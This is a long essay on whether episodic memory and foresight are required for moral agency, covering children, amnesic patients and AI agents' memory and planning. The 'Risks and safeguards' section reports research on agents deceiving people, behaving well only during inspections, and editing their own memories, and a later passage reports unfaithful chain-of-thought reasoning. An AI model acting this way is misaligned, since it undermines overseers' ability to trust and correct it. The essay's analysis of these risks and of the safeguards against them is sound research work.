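Three-year-olds already take some promises seriously, even though promises connect a person's past with her future and so ought to be a better case for Gerrans and Kennett. In 2017 Patricia Kanngiesser, Bahar Köymen and Michael Tomasello reported three studies with 278 children aged three and five. When a partner broke a promise to share stickers, children of both ages protested. Children who had promised to go on with a cleaning task kept at it longer than those who hadn't promised or had only been reminded to clean.

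These promises lasted for minutes, and the children were still in the room with the mess. Hoerl and McCormack could say that a three-year-old adds "I have to clean up" to her picture of the present, and keeps cleaning as long as she believes it. She doesn't need to think about when she promised. Ines, by contrast, had to keep her promise for a month.

Children also take years to understand how a commitment differs from a stated plan. In 1988 Catherine Mant and Josef Perner told children stories about someone who announces a plan and then doesn't carry it out. Most children under about nine blamed the speaker whether or not a friend was relying on the plan. They knew that people ought to do what they say, but not that breaking a promise is wrong partly because someone was counting on it.

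Guilt also seems to begin early in a simple form. Amrisha Vaish, Malinda Carpenter and Tomasello arranged mishaps for about 60 two-year-olds and 60 three-year-olds, varying whether the child caused the mishap and whether it harmed another person. The two-year-olds did more to repair the damage when it had harmed someone, no matter who had caused it. The three-year-olds did the most when they had caused the harm themselves, which suggests guilt and not only sympathy.

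When Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian asked children how another child would feel after stealing sweets, most four-year-olds expected the thief to be happy, while most eight-year-olds expected him to feel bad. The four-year-olds knew that stealing is wrong, but seem to have focused on the thief getting what he wanted. Kristin Lagattuta later found that seven-year-olds and adults were more likely than younger children to explain a rule-breaker's feelings by mentioning rules and what might happen next. This fits the idea that foresight makes wrongdoing less attractive, though older children are also better at explaining themselves.

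A three-year-old can feel guilty about damage she has just done, and a year later still expect a thief to enjoy the sweets he stole. Feeling guilty about harm she can see requires much less than predicting how a wrongdoer will feel afterwards.

### Measuring both in the same children

Researchers have seldom tested the same children on both how well they plan and how well they behave. Such tests are needed to show whether the children who plan well are also the ones who behave well, because comparing average ages can't. Most of the closely related studies measure how children understand other people's minds or feelings, and their results are mixed.

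*Self-projection in middle childhood* describes an experiment in which Chris Moore and colleagues let three- and four-year-olds choose between getting stickers at once and waiting. Four-year-olds who better understood other people's beliefs and desires were more likely to wait so that they could share with a partner. The three-year-olds showed no such connection. In *The Curious Relation between Theory of Mind and Sharing*, Cowell, Samek and colleagues (2015) tested 98 preschoolers and found that those who understood false beliefs shared less. Perhaps these children had worked out that the other child wouldn't know what they had kept.

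Foresight can serve selfish purposes too. According to *Five-Year-Old Preschoolers' Sharing is Influenced by Anticipated Reciprocation*, five-year-olds gave more stickers to a partner who could later return the favour, although they still gave some to a partner who couldn't. *Sharing and Allocation in Preschool Children* reports that preschoolers share more if they expect negative feelings after behaving badly, which comes closest to what Gerrans and Kennett call dynamic evaluation. But a child can expect to feel bad because she knows that selfish people usually do, without imagining herself in any particular scene.

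Sharing also does not simply improve as thinking becomes more sophisticated. Flook, Zahn-Waxler and Davidson (2019), in *Developmental Differences in Prosocial Behavior Between Preschool and Late Elementary School*, compared 46 preschoolers with 52 children aged about ten. The younger children divided things more equally among different recipients, and their giving was more closely related to how good they thought the recipient was.

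The evidence about regret is better. O'Connor and colleagues tested 326 children for the 2014 paper that linked regret to better choices the next day. Among six- and seven-year-olds, the link held after the researchers controlled for age and verbal ability, and they ruled out the possibility that the children without regret had just forgotten what was in the boxes. These choices were about prizes, but in 2019 Brenda Uprichard and McCormack found that children who regretted passing up a chance to be generous were more likely to be generous later.

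This is good evidence that thinking about the past in a particular way helps children behave better, and thinking about the future may do the same for adults. In *Back to the future*, Cernadas Curotto, Sander and colleagues (2022) tested 48 adults and found that those who spent one minute thinking about the future helped more in a computer game than those who spent it naming animals. But children call things wrong for years before regret appears at six or seven, so regret can't be what makes moral judgement possible.

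### Children who never acquire episodic memory

Unlike K.C., who had 30 years to become a moral agent before his accident, children with developmental amnesia grow up with impaired memory for events. They usually have damage to the hippocampus on both sides, often because they were short of oxygen around birth. *Slowly learned but not forgotten* summarizes the first three cases, which Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described in 1997. By adolescence or early adulthood, these patients had normal intelligence, literacy and general knowledge, but great difficulty remembering particular events. Researchers have since found the same pattern in people injured in middle childhood or early adolescence, but those cases are less useful here because the patients first had some years of ordinary memory.

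Developmental amnesia usually becomes noticeable in the preschool years. According to *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia*, parents notice that the child can't remember birthday parties or say what she did that day. Yet these children learn general facts from events they can't recall, as Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018) discuss in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*. Such a child might likewise learn that hitting hurts people without remembering anyone who got hurt.

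If people need mental time travel to become moral agents, and these children never have it, they should grow up without moral agency. But some of them may be able to imagine their future. A woman known as H.C. lost about 45% of the volume of her hippocampus on each side after breathing problems as a newborn. Donna Kwan and colleagues found that she had trouble imagining future events when they gave her a single word, such as "coffee", to start from. Hurley, Maguire and Vargha-Khadem (2011), in *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios*, gave her fuller cues, such as the next time she would meet a friend. H.C. did about as well as 14 healthy women and rated what she imagined as just as vivid.

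That result is a little less clear than the title suggests. H.C. scored slightly above the healthy women's average when she imagined fictitious scenes such as a harbour. On the three scenarios about her own future, she scored about one and a half standard deviations below it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with one patient and three scenarios, only a large difference would have been.

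Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, tested Jon, who had lost half the volume of his hippocampus on each side. Like H.C., he could construct future scenes. A group of 21 children who had lacked oxygen as newborns could also construct scenes, at least fictitious ones, although they were poor at recalling recent events. Hurley and colleagues suggest that such people use their general knowledge and don't truly visualise a scene. If so, H.C. might describe next Christmas well because she knows what Christmases are like.

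If H.C. really does imagine her future, she lacks only episodic memory, and Gerrans and Kennett can say that foresight made her an agent. If she is only reporting what usually happens, she may lack foresight too. Either way, if she is a moral agent, her case is hard to reconcile with the idea that a person needs normal episodic memory to become one.

Her everyday life suggests that she is. *Memory as Social Glue* describes a friendly, even-tempered woman who finished an ordinary high school. At 23 she was engaged and had seven close relationships, about as many as other young women, although she took part in fewer social activities than they did. She also scored normally on tests of understanding other people's beliefs and feelings, including one about social blunders. Rabin, Carson and colleagues (2013), in *Imagining Other People's Experiences in a Person with Impaired Episodic Memory*,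 point out that such tests involve strangers or fictional characters, whereas most of our obligations are to people we know and share a past with.

A German man known as ML was doing less well at 27, when Staniloiu, Borsutzky and colleagues (2013) examined him for *Social cognition in a case of amnesia with neurodevelopmental mechanisms*. Born seven weeks early, he scored above average on several intelligence tests but could recall only one event from his life, his father's attempted suicide. He reported normal or better empathy, and he did nearly as well as healthy people at working out what the characters in a film were thinking. But he lived in supervised accommodation and trusted people too readily. Although he carried a written reminder in his wallet not to give people money, he kept lending it and seldom got it back.

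ML's note casts doubt on whether a diary could guide the Ines who can't relive her past. He had the fact he needed in writing, where he needed it, and it didn't guide him. But he may have ignored it for reasons unrelated to memory. His scans also suggested damage to the amygdala, and people with amygdala damage can be unusually trusting. H.C., whose memory is about as poor, isn't known for being unusually trusting. Lending money to people who ask for it is also imprudent rather than immoral.

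Staniloiu and colleagues also had ML divide an imaginary 100 euros with someone else, and he gave away 15. When he was the recipient, he accepted every offer, even one euro. They see hints of an abnormal attitude to fairness in this, but his choices had no effect on what they paid him.

Nobody seems to have given people with developmental amnesia the most relevant tests, such as Smetana's questions about rules, stories about accidents and broken promises, and interviews about guilt. Researchers could also ask the families of people with the condition whether they own up to what they have done once reminded of it. A capacity for friendship is only indirect evidence of moral agency.

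### The age of criminal responsibility

Legislators also have to decide when children can be held criminally responsible. Children can be prosecuted from age 10 in England and Wales, 12 in Scotland and 14 in Germany. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child reports in *General comment No. 24* (2019) that 14 is the most common minimum age worldwide, and urges every country to set its minimum at least that high.

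The Committee argues that children of 12 or 13 are still developing the capacity for abstract reasoning, so they are unlikely to understand the impact of their actions or follow criminal proceedings. It adds that adolescents' brains are changing in ways that affect risk-taking and impulse control. These reasons have little to do with memory. A 12-year-old defendant can remember the burglary he committed last week. He may also have imagined spending the money, yet given little thought to the people who lived in the house.

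Some countries use two ages, for example 7 and 14, and presume that a child between them isn't responsible unless the court finds him mature enough. Until Parliament abolished a similar rule in 1998, prosecutors in England had to show that a child under 14 knew that what he did was seriously wrong and not just naughty. The Committee thinks that judging each child individually gives courts too much discretion and leads to discrimination, even though it sounds fairer than using a fixed age.

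These ages are poor evidence about when moral agency begins. The Committee also wants to keep children out of criminal courts because the experience harms them, which would be a reason for a high minimum age even if ten-year-olds were fully responsible. Parents hold children to account much earlier. If Lucia's eight-year-old brother breaks her toy out of spite, Marco can reasonably expect him to admit it, apologise and help mend the toy.

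### What the order of development permits

Three-year-olds are a problem for defenders of the diachronicity constraint. Defenders could say that a three-year-old's few memories of particular events are enough mental time travel for moral judgement, but that would make the constraint very undemanding, and many of the brain-damaged patients they cite would satisfy it too. Or they could require the richer ability that develops at four or five, and argue that three-year-olds can't yet reflect on their judgements and so don't make moral ones. But a child who says that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it has already reflected to some extent, and any further reflection she needs may depend more on reasoning and language than on reliving her past.

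Children make short-term promises at three, but they don't understand why others rely on a promise, or regret their own choices, until several years after they can put events in order. This timing is consistent with the view that keeping commitments and answering for past acts require memory and foresight. It is also consistent with the view that they require self-control, language and an understanding of other people, all of which improve over the same years.

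Developmental amnesia could help separate these explanations, because people who have it can grow up with normal language and intelligence. One of ML's tests resembles a small commitment. An examiner borrowed something from him, and he was supposed to ask for it back at the end of the session. He didn't, and when the examiner hinted, he replied, "Yes, there was something." He would probably also have forgotten a promise to look after Marco's children. But Gerrans and Kennett's argument depends more on whether he would have felt bound by the promise once reminded of it.

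## What counts as episodic memory in a machine, and what has been built

Computers easily keep records of the past. A calendar program can store the words of a promise for years and display them on the right day, which K.C. could not have done, but nobody thinks the program remembers making the promise. To decide whether a machine has episodic memory, we need criteria that exclude the calendar without excluding every machine in advance.

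### Six criteria

1. The system can store an event that happened only once.
2. It keeps what happened, where and when together, so that retrieving one detail brings back the others.
3. It can find the event from part of its content, such as a name or a place.
4. Its record includes what the system itself did, and distinguishes this from what it observed or learned from somebody else.
5. It can use the record in a situation that nobody had in mind when the system stored it.
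6. It has autonoetic awareness, the sense that the remembered experience is its own.

A calendar entry has a date and a place, and can be found by searching for a person's name. But the calendar has no actions of its own to record, and it can't apply an old entry to a new problem.

*A Proposal for Intelligent Agents with Episodic Memory* (Murphy, Vacaro and colleagues, 2020) also requires storage from a single exposure and recall from a partial cue. Several of the other criteria come from research on animals, which can't report what they remember. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson studied scrub-jays, birds that hide insect larvae, which rot, and nuts, which keep. When the jays returned after different intervals, where they searched depended on which food they had hidden, where, and how long ago.

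Davies and Clayton explain that these details must also form a single memory, and that the animal must be able to use it flexibly. The jays used theirs flexibly by combining it with something they learned only after hiding the food. Most studies of other species have tested only whether the animal retains the details.

An animal that expects a test can prepare its response during the event and produce it later without thinking back. Some researchers therefore test animals on details that had no importance at the time. This kind of test matters even more for machines, because engineers often train a system on the same question they will later ask it. Other experiments test whether animals remember where information came from. Rats, for example, could distinguish information they had generated themselves from information the experimenter had supplied.

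Passing one such test doesn't prove much. People have episodic memory but sometimes fail these tests, and a person's results on different tests aren't necessarily related. *Episodic Memory in Animals* (Boyle and Brown, 2024) also traces doubts about whether animals have episodic memory partly to unresolved philosophical issues, which more experiments wouldn't settle.

No accepted behavioural test detects autonoetic awareness, so psychologists rely on what people say about their memories. *Synthesizing the temporal self*, a paper on robot models of autobiographical memory, describes this side of memory as relatively neglected even in research on humans. Language models' reports are poor evidence of awareness, because the models learn from human writing and can produce a moving description of a childhood they never had.

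Animal researchers usually write "episodic-like memory" to avoid claiming too much, while AI researchers write "episodic memory". In *Elements of episodic memory: insights from artificial agents*, the philosophers Alexandria Boyle and Andrea Blomkvist warn that the AI usage makes machines look more human than the evidence warrants, which especially worries them because episodic memory plays a role in ethics. They recommend the term "event memory" for explicit memories that combine several details of a past event but may lack any sense of pastness or ownership. A system could have event memory without meeting the sixth criterion.

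### Replay and episodic control

Before 2023, much of the work on event memory was in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. DQN, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, learned to play Atari games this way. After each move, it stored the screen, its action, the reward that followed and the next screen. During training, it drew these records at random and used them to adjust its neural network, so it could learn from a single lucky move many times.

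Some later programs used prioritised replay, which favours surprising records, where the reward was much higher or lower than the program predicted. Hindsight replay treats a failure as if the program had been aiming for the result it got, so a robot arm that misses its target can still learn how to reach the place it hit.

When DQN plays after training, it uses only its network, not the stored records. In this respect it resembles the children with developmental amnesia, who learn facts from events they can't recall. Engineers also use replay to stop a network from losing an old skill while it learns a new one, but Boyle and Blomkvist point out that the records used for this can be isolated pictures that don't describe any event. Even so, Boyle (2024) argues in *Experience replay algorithms and the function of episodic memory* that replay can serve as an idealised model of episodic memory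 and may help explain what episodic memory is for.

A program that uses *episodic control* stores how well each action turned out. When choosing what to do, it looks for past situations that resemble the present one and repeats the action that did best, so one success can be enough to learn from. In a three-dimensional maze where rewards were very rare, a 2016 program of this type learned from the few it found, while none of the programs its developers compared it with learned a successful strategy. But a program that keeps repeating an early success may never discover anything better. On 57 Atari games, another program, Neural Episodic Control, led at first, but prioritised replay eventually overtook it.

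Episodic control meets the criteria of storage after one exposure and recall by content. It retrieves something closer to a recommendation than a memory, for example that turning left in a similar corridor once earned a high reward. The record needn't show when this happened or what else happened at the time.

In other reinforcement-learning programs, the "episodic memory" is a copy of the network's internal state, which lets the program resume where it left off. Murphy and colleagues objected that nobody can decode such a copy to find out what happened in a particular episode. They proposed storing changes to the set of objects present and to the relations between them, so that an agent could regenerate a past scene and move forwards or backwards through it. They had built only some of the components when they published the proposal.

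### Remembering a dance

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards mental time travel*, tried to give agents a more human kind of recall. A person can remember a scene from a show in detail without reviewing everything that has happened since. Their method imitates this in four steps:

1. Divide the agent's experience into chunks of equal length, and store each chunk as a sequence.
2. Average the contents of each chunk to make a summary.
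3. Compare the present situation with every summary, and give each chunk a relevance score.
4. Search moment by moment through only the most relevant chunks, and combine what they yield, giving more weight to the more relevant ones.

If *x* is the present input and *S* the set of summaries, the relevance scores are *R* = softmax(*Q*(*x*) · *S*), where *Q* is a learned transformation and softmax turns the results into positive numbers that add up to 1. The memory then returns the sum of *R*ᵢ × attention(*x*, *C*ᵢ) over the *k* most relevant chunks *C*ᵢ. Attention is a standard operation that picks out the parts of a sequence relevant to a given input.

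This saves a lot of computation. With 100 chunks of 32 moments each, an ordinary search compares the present with all 3,200 moments, while this one compares it with 100 summaries and then with the 32 moments in each chunk it opens.

In one test, an agent watched between two and eight "dancers" in a simple two-dimensional world. Each moved in its own pattern for 16 steps, with a pause of 16 or 48 steps before the next dance. The agent then had to go to the dancer who had performed a particular dance, such as a square. No single step identifies a dance, so the agent had to remember the whole sequence. With eight dances, the chunked memory still did well. Another type of memory did much worse, even though it could search the entire performance.

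Another test involved learning words. In training, the agent heard the name of each new object once, did up to two unrelated tasks, and then had to find an object by name. Trained agents could still find the objects after ten unrelated tasks. They could also recall words from four rounds earlier. Training had never required them to keep a word beyond the round in which they learned it, so this comes fairly close to an unexpected question.

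The word test is good evidence that the memory can store something after one exposure, and the dances show that it keeps the steps of an event together. Neither result shows that the agent relives anything. The paper's "mental time travel" is a detailed search through a stored sequence.

### Memory written in sentences

Much of this work has since moved to language-model agents, programs in which a language model acts over many steps. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so an agent that runs for weeks needs to keep most of its past elsewhere. The simplest method is to record events in ordinary sentences and put the useful ones back into the context window when the model has to act. The Ines who can't relive her past uses her diary in much the same way.

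*Generative Agents* (Park and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential system of this type, which ran 25 characters in a simulated town using the version of ChatGPT available at the time. Each character had a "memory stream", a dated list of sentences such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries". Two or three times a day, the model also drew general conclusions from recent entries, and the system added these to the list. A character named Maria could use such conclusions to suggest a birthday present for a neighbour who liked mathematical music, but when she had no access to them she said she didn't know what he liked, although the two had met many times.

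The developers gave a character, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited others, Maria agreed to help her decorate, and five characters came at the right time. When 100 people ranked answers to interview questions by how believable they were, the full system's answers did better than those from versions with less memory and those that human crowdworkers wrote in character. But a believable answer can be false, and the simulation covered only two days, so it did not test whether a character could keep a promise for a month.

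### When a promise fails to surface

The system chooses which sentences to put in front of the model by giving each one three scores:

- Recency is 0.995 to the power of the number of simulated hours since the system last retrieved the sentence. It falls by half in just under six days.
- Importance is the language model's own rating, from 1 for something like brushing one's teeth to 10 for something like a break-up. The model gives this rating once, when the system stores the sentence.
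- Relevance measures how close the sentence is in meaning to the present situation. The system represents both as lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them.

It then rescales each of the three scores so that the lowest in the stream becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, adds them together, and passes on the top-scoring sentences that fit in the context window.

Suppose Ines is a character in such a town. Thirty days ago, she promised Marco that she would look after his children on the 14th. On the 13th, a friend offers her a ticket to a concert on the 14th, and the system searches her memory stream for anything that bears on the offer. In this simplified example, where all the numbers are illustrative, the stream contains three events and the system can retrieve only two.

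| Stored event | Hours since last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised Marco to look after his children on the 14th | 720 | 0.027 | 8 | 0.35 | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1.00 |
| Talked with a friend about how good the band is | 3 | 0.985 | 5 | 0.80 | 1 + 0.50 + 1 = 2.50 |
| Saw a poster for the concert | 24 | 0.887 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 + 0 + 0.89 = 1.79 |

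The promise comes last, so the model decides about the ticket without it. A higher importance rating, even a 10, wouldn't help, because the promise is already rated the most important of the three events and so already gets the full score of 1 for importance.

The system would retrieve the promise if something had recently brought it up. If Marco had rung 12 hours ago and the system had retrieved the promise then, the promise's recency would be 0.942 and its total 1.56, while the poster's total would fall to 0.89. The system would also retrieve the promise if it searched for what Ines was doing on the 14th. With relevance scores of 0.80 for the promise, 0.50 for the conversation and 0.55 for the poster, the promise would come first, with a total of 2.00. But somebody has to design the agent to check its commitments before it accepts an invitation.

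Real context windows hold far more than two sentences, but real memory streams can contain thousands of entries. *Generative Agents* stores plans as well as observations, so if the system had turned a promise into a plan for Saturday, it could still retrieve the plan even if it failed to retrieve the original promise.

This weakness matters for Gerrans and Kennett's account because they think people need mental time travel to resist whatever attracts them at the moment. This retrieval rule favours what is recent and what resembles the present situation, so when a temptation arises, it tends to retrieve more thoughts about the temptation.

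The rule is still widely used. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories use it, and the agents in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) still store importance scores and retrieve memories by a weighted rule. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city travel, keeps recency and importance but also matches keywords, places and times. Matching times might retrieve the promise, since it concerns the same Saturday as the concert.

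### What agents store now, and how they fail

Many of today's coding agents also keep memory files that they can update themselves. Such a file may contain the command that runs a project's tests or a note that the user prefers short answers. These are facts and instructions, so the file is closer to semantic memory. Agents in medicine more often keep a record of encounters. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* uses "episodic memory" for records of the "what, when, and where" of specific interactions, which might include a patient's earlier conversations with a chatbot. Such a record meets the binding criterion, but we can't tell from the label whether it meets any of the others.

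The characters in *Generative Agents* showed several ways a text memory can fail. One character had heard about a candidate for mayor but answered that he hadn't been following the election closely. Another, Tom, knew what he was supposed to discuss with Isabella at her party but wasn't sure there was a party, because the system had retrieved the sentence about the discussion and missed the one about the party.

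Isabella, a character run by a language model, correctly reported that Sam was standing for mayor, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Another character, Yuriko, described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. The model had learned about the eighteenth-century economist in training and mixed this with Yuriko's memories, much as a person might lose track of where they learned something. Park and colleagues found that characters rarely made up a memory entirely, but newer models may make different mistakes.

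Agents can also get events in the wrong order. Many systems cut documents into passages and store them with little information about where each came from. If one passage records that Marco needs a sitter and another that he has found one, the agent has to determine which came later. Dates would solve this if the system stored them and the model used them.

Benchmarks such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval now directly test whether a system can recall and reason about conversations from earlier sessions. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Relive Past Experiences?*, test whether a system connects the right emotion with the right event, which is closer to Gerrans and Kennett's concerns. They stored 8,030 short texts, each with a label such as "joy" or "embarrassment", and asked 1,103 questions about particular texts. The system could retrieve only one text for each question.

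| How the system searched | Right event | Right emotion | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| By facts | 71.62% | 81.32% | 71.62% |
| By emotion | 4.44% | 28.65% | 4.44% |
| By facts and emotion, adding the scores | 72.17% | 82.41% | 72.17% |
| By facts, then working out the emotion again | 71.62% | 63.74% | 53.58% |

Searching by facts produced 313 wrong events, but the emotion was still right in 107 of these cases, so checking only the emotion would have made the memory seem better than it was. In the last row, the system had a correct event but gave it the wrong emotion 199 times.

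These scores don't measure the best current assistants, because the experiment used small models for searching and answering. The texts also didn't describe the system's own experiences, and the emotions were only labels. But the mistake would matter in an agent that used such labels to guide its choices. If it attached the embarrassment of one broken promise to a different event, it might become wary of the wrong person.

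### Whether language-model agents still lack episodic memory

Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that episodic memory is the missing piece for agents that work over long periods. They want an agent to combine long-term storage, explicit reasoning about what it has stored, learning from a single exposure, memory of specific instances, and memory of their context.

Each existing method provides only some of these. Text in the context window captures a specific event and its circumstances, but it doesn't last. An external store lasts, but often loses the circumstances in which the agent learned something. Additional training changes the model permanently, but usually needs many examples and doesn't preserve the particular event. Pink and colleagues propose combining the methods. The agent would move events from the context window to an external store, bring them back when needed,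 and gradually train the model on what they have in common.

Pink and colleagues consider the objection that larger context windows will make all this unnecessary. They reply that a window large enough for everything would be very expensive, and that compressing the contents would risk losing important details. This is a reasonable argument about cost, but it doesn't show that an agent with its whole history in its context window would lack event memory. Such an agent could do very well on the first three criteria. Their five properties also don't include the distinction between what the agent did and what it learned from others, which matters when somebody has to answer for an act.

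A current language-model agent with a dated text store, in the style of *Generative Agents*, does as follows:

| Criterion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Storage after one exposure | Met | The system writes each event down as it happens |
| What, where and when together | Partly met | Entries have dates, but a sentence or summary may omit the place or the people |
| Recall by content | Partly met | A search by meaning works, but can miss what matters most |
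| Its own part in the event | Partly met | The store describes the agent's acts, but doesn't reliably separate them from other information |
| Use in new situations | Partly met | The model can reason from an old event, but only if the system retrieves it |
| Autonoetic awareness | No evidence | The model can describe the feeling whether or not it has it |

The fourth criterion is the hardest to judge. In *Generative Agents*, the sentence about Isabella setting out pastries has the same form as one about Maria studying chemistry, so only the name shows which act was Isabella's own. The developers also gave each character initial memories. John Lin's stream records that he has known the couple next door for a few years, although the simulation had only just begun. A better design could label each entry as something the agent did, saw, heard or received from its developers. Even a perfect record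 would leave open whether the past it describes is the machine's own.

An older robot called iCub did impressively well on the fifth criterion with fewer resources. It had to build the tallest tower it could from blocks of various shapes, having previously encountered each shape with only one other. It solved the problem by combining information from different past episodes, much as people seem to combine pieces of memory to imagine something new.

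An agent with a dated text store can reasonably be said to have event memory in Boyle and Blomkvist's sense. This memory lets it do much of what Ines does with her diary, though the store has the diary's weaknesses and some of its own.

### Risks and safeguards

In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied and mitigated*, DeChant (2025) sets aside the question of experience and counts a functional equivalent as episodic memory. He expects such memory to make agents more capable and harder to control.

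Episodic memory could help a machine deceive people. An agent can deny wrongdoing without remembering anything, but deceiving people over a long period requires keeping track of what it did and what it told them. DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. This is weak evidence about episodic memory, because a scratchpad holds current reasoning rather than a record of the past.

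An agent might also retain private information, or learn when safety inspections usually happen and behave well only then. Or it might draw the wrong lesson from an event. In DeChant's example, a household robot sees its owner go to a neighbour's flat to borrow sugar. Later, when somebody asks the robot to bake cookies, it tries to fetch sugar from the same flat, because it hasn't understood that it needs the neighbour's permission to go in.

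The same records could make agents safer. People could use them to monitor what an agent has done and to explain why. They could also withhold them from the agent. An agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact, but its own history isn't public, so DeChant thinks this is the easiest information to keep from it. He proposes four safeguards:

- People can interpret the memories, directly or through reliable summaries and answers to questions.
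- Users can add and delete memories.
- The memories are in a format that users can separate from the rest of the system.
- The agent can't edit its memories once it has stored them.

Some of DeChant's rules conflict with other researchers' plans. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* considers agents' management of their own memory a lasting achievement of *Generative Agents*, but an agent that rewrites its own memory file breaks DeChant's last rule. Pink and colleagues want to train models on their accumulated experiences, but DeChant points out that researchers can't yet reliably remove information from a trained model. Keeping the original records in a separate store would help with monitoring, but deleting a record there wouldn't remove what the model had learned from it.

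The right to delete memories protects a user's privacy, but it could harm other people. If Ines had an agent promise Marco a babysitter and then deleted the conversation, the agent would have no record of the promise. DeChant also suggests that users could add episodes an agent never took part in, as examples to follow or avoid. Unless the memory store marks these as additions, the agent might treat somebody else's act as its own, just as Ines might seem to remember walking out on a job that her friend left.

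## What counts as foresight in a machine, and what has been shown

An agent with a dated text store can look up what it promised Marco, but it may also need to look ahead to decide whether to keep the promise. Machines have long made predictions. The Antikythera mechanism, a device about two thousand years old recovered from the Aegean Sea in 1901, showed the future positions of the sun and planets. Bulley (2018), in *The role of prospective cognition in human decision-making*, reports that it would probably have predicted even the solar eclipse of August 2017. Nobody thinks the mechanism imagined an eclipse. The foresight belonged to the people who used its predictions, most likely to time their farming and religious festivals.

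In *The History and Future of Human Prospection*, Bulley contrasts the kind of prediction involved in perception or reinforcement learning with full mental time travel into the future, and thinks researchers still need to connect the two. Arguments about whether machines have foresight often go wrong because people use the word for different points on the wide range from one to the other.

### Four grades of foresight

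- **Prediction:** the system predicts its next input. A language model does this when it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word.
- **Rollouts:** the system has a model of how the world changes, and uses it to compute a sequence of future states before it acts.
- **Weighing options:** the system represents what would follow from each thing it could do, and this affects what it does.
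- **Imagining its own future:** the system represents a future event as something that will happen to it.

Baumeister and Vohs (2016) describe two ways of thinking about the future, as a single path that nobody can yet see or as a "matrix of choice points". A weather program needs only the single path, because it computes rollouts of the atmosphere but has no options to weigh. Ines has to consider both a Saturday at Marco's and a Saturday at the concert, one of which will never happen, so she needs the choice points.

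A system can also choose well without computing rollouts. It can learn from experience that one action usually turns out better, store that action's value, and choose by it, as episodic control programs do.

Imagining one's own future has a weaker and a stricter form. The weaker form is representing a fact about one's future, as a delivery robot does when it predicts that its battery will be empty by four o'clock. K.C. could understand facts like that, but he had lost the stricter form, which is mental time travel.

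### How a program plans by simulation

MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games although nobody had programmed the rules into its model. It chooses a move as follows:

1. One network turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, the internal state.
2. A second network takes this state and a possible move, and predicts the next internal state and any immediate reward.
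3. A third network estimates which moves look promising from there and how much reward will follow in the long run.
4. The program repeats the second and third steps along many branches, explores the promising ones further, and then usually plays the move it has explored most.

In board games, MuZero ran 800 of these simulations for each move. Its internal states were trained only to predict rewards, good moves and long-run values, so it didn't need to predict what the board would look like. So its simulations can guide a choice without containing anything like a picture of the future.

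Dreamer, a series of programs by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, uses simulation during training, whereas MuZero uses it when choosing a move. Dreamer learns a model of its surroundings and trains a decision network on short sequences that the model generates. When it acts, it normally uses only the trained network. Somebody who watched only the two programs' moves couldn't easily tell this difference. A 2023 version of Dreamer learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples.

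Researchers have since built world models from large collections of video. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) can control a robot arm by predicting the results of possible movements and choosing those that should bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. After moving, it plans again from a new camera image. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates a scene that a person or a program can explore for a few minutes. Genie 3 has no goal in the scene, so any weighing of options is left to the person or program exploring it.

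### Keeping a promise by arithmetic

Suppose a program that plans with rollouts has promised to look after Marco's children. If it keeps the promise, it gets a reward of -1 now and 3 two steps later, when Marco returns the favour. If it breaks the promise, it gets 1 now and -2 two steps later, when Marco refuses to help.

The program multiplies a reward by a discount factor once for each step until the reward arrives. With a factor of 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of its full value. With a factor of 0.3, it counts for only 0.09.

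| Option | Value with a factor of 0.9 | Value with a factor of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | −1 + 0.81 × 3 = 1.43 | −1 + 0.09 × 3 = −0.73 |
| Break the promise | 1 − 0.81 × 2 = −0.62 | 1 − 0.09 × 2 = 0.82 |

The program keeps the promise in the first case and breaks it in the second. The choice changes at a factor of about 0.63. The program makes the same forecast in both cases, including Marco's reaction, so a failure to foresee what would happen doesn't explain why it breaks the promise when the factor is lower.

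The calculation doesn't represent a self either. The same numbers could describe moves in a board game or a choice the program is making for a stranger. Gerrans and Kennett think people resist temptation by feeling a future they recognise as their own. That may be true of people, but an engineer can make a program give the future enough weight by setting one number to 0.9.

This program would keep the promise only out of prudence. If Marco were moving abroad and could neither return the favour nor refuse one later, keeping the promise would be worth −1 and breaking it 1, whatever the discount factor. Engineers could add a penalty for breaking promises, but that would change what the program values without improving its foresight.

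### Forecasts that a model writes down

Reasoning language models, which became common after OpenAI released o1 in 2024, write out intermediate steps before they answer. Given a description of Marco's situation, such a model can produce a rollout in words, writing what would follow from keeping the promise and from breaking it, and then compare the two. The forecast can affect the answer because the model generates each new part of the text from what it has already written.

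A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. A model's forecast about Marco might likewise be a plausible explanation for an answer it reached some other way. One way to check is to change a consequence in the written reasoning, let the model continue, and see whether its answer changes.

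### Planning ahead within a text

A language model might also plan without writing the plan down. To look for such plans, researchers often train a probe, a small separate program, to read information from the model's internal activity. Even if the probe can predict a word the model will produce later, the model may not have planned that word.

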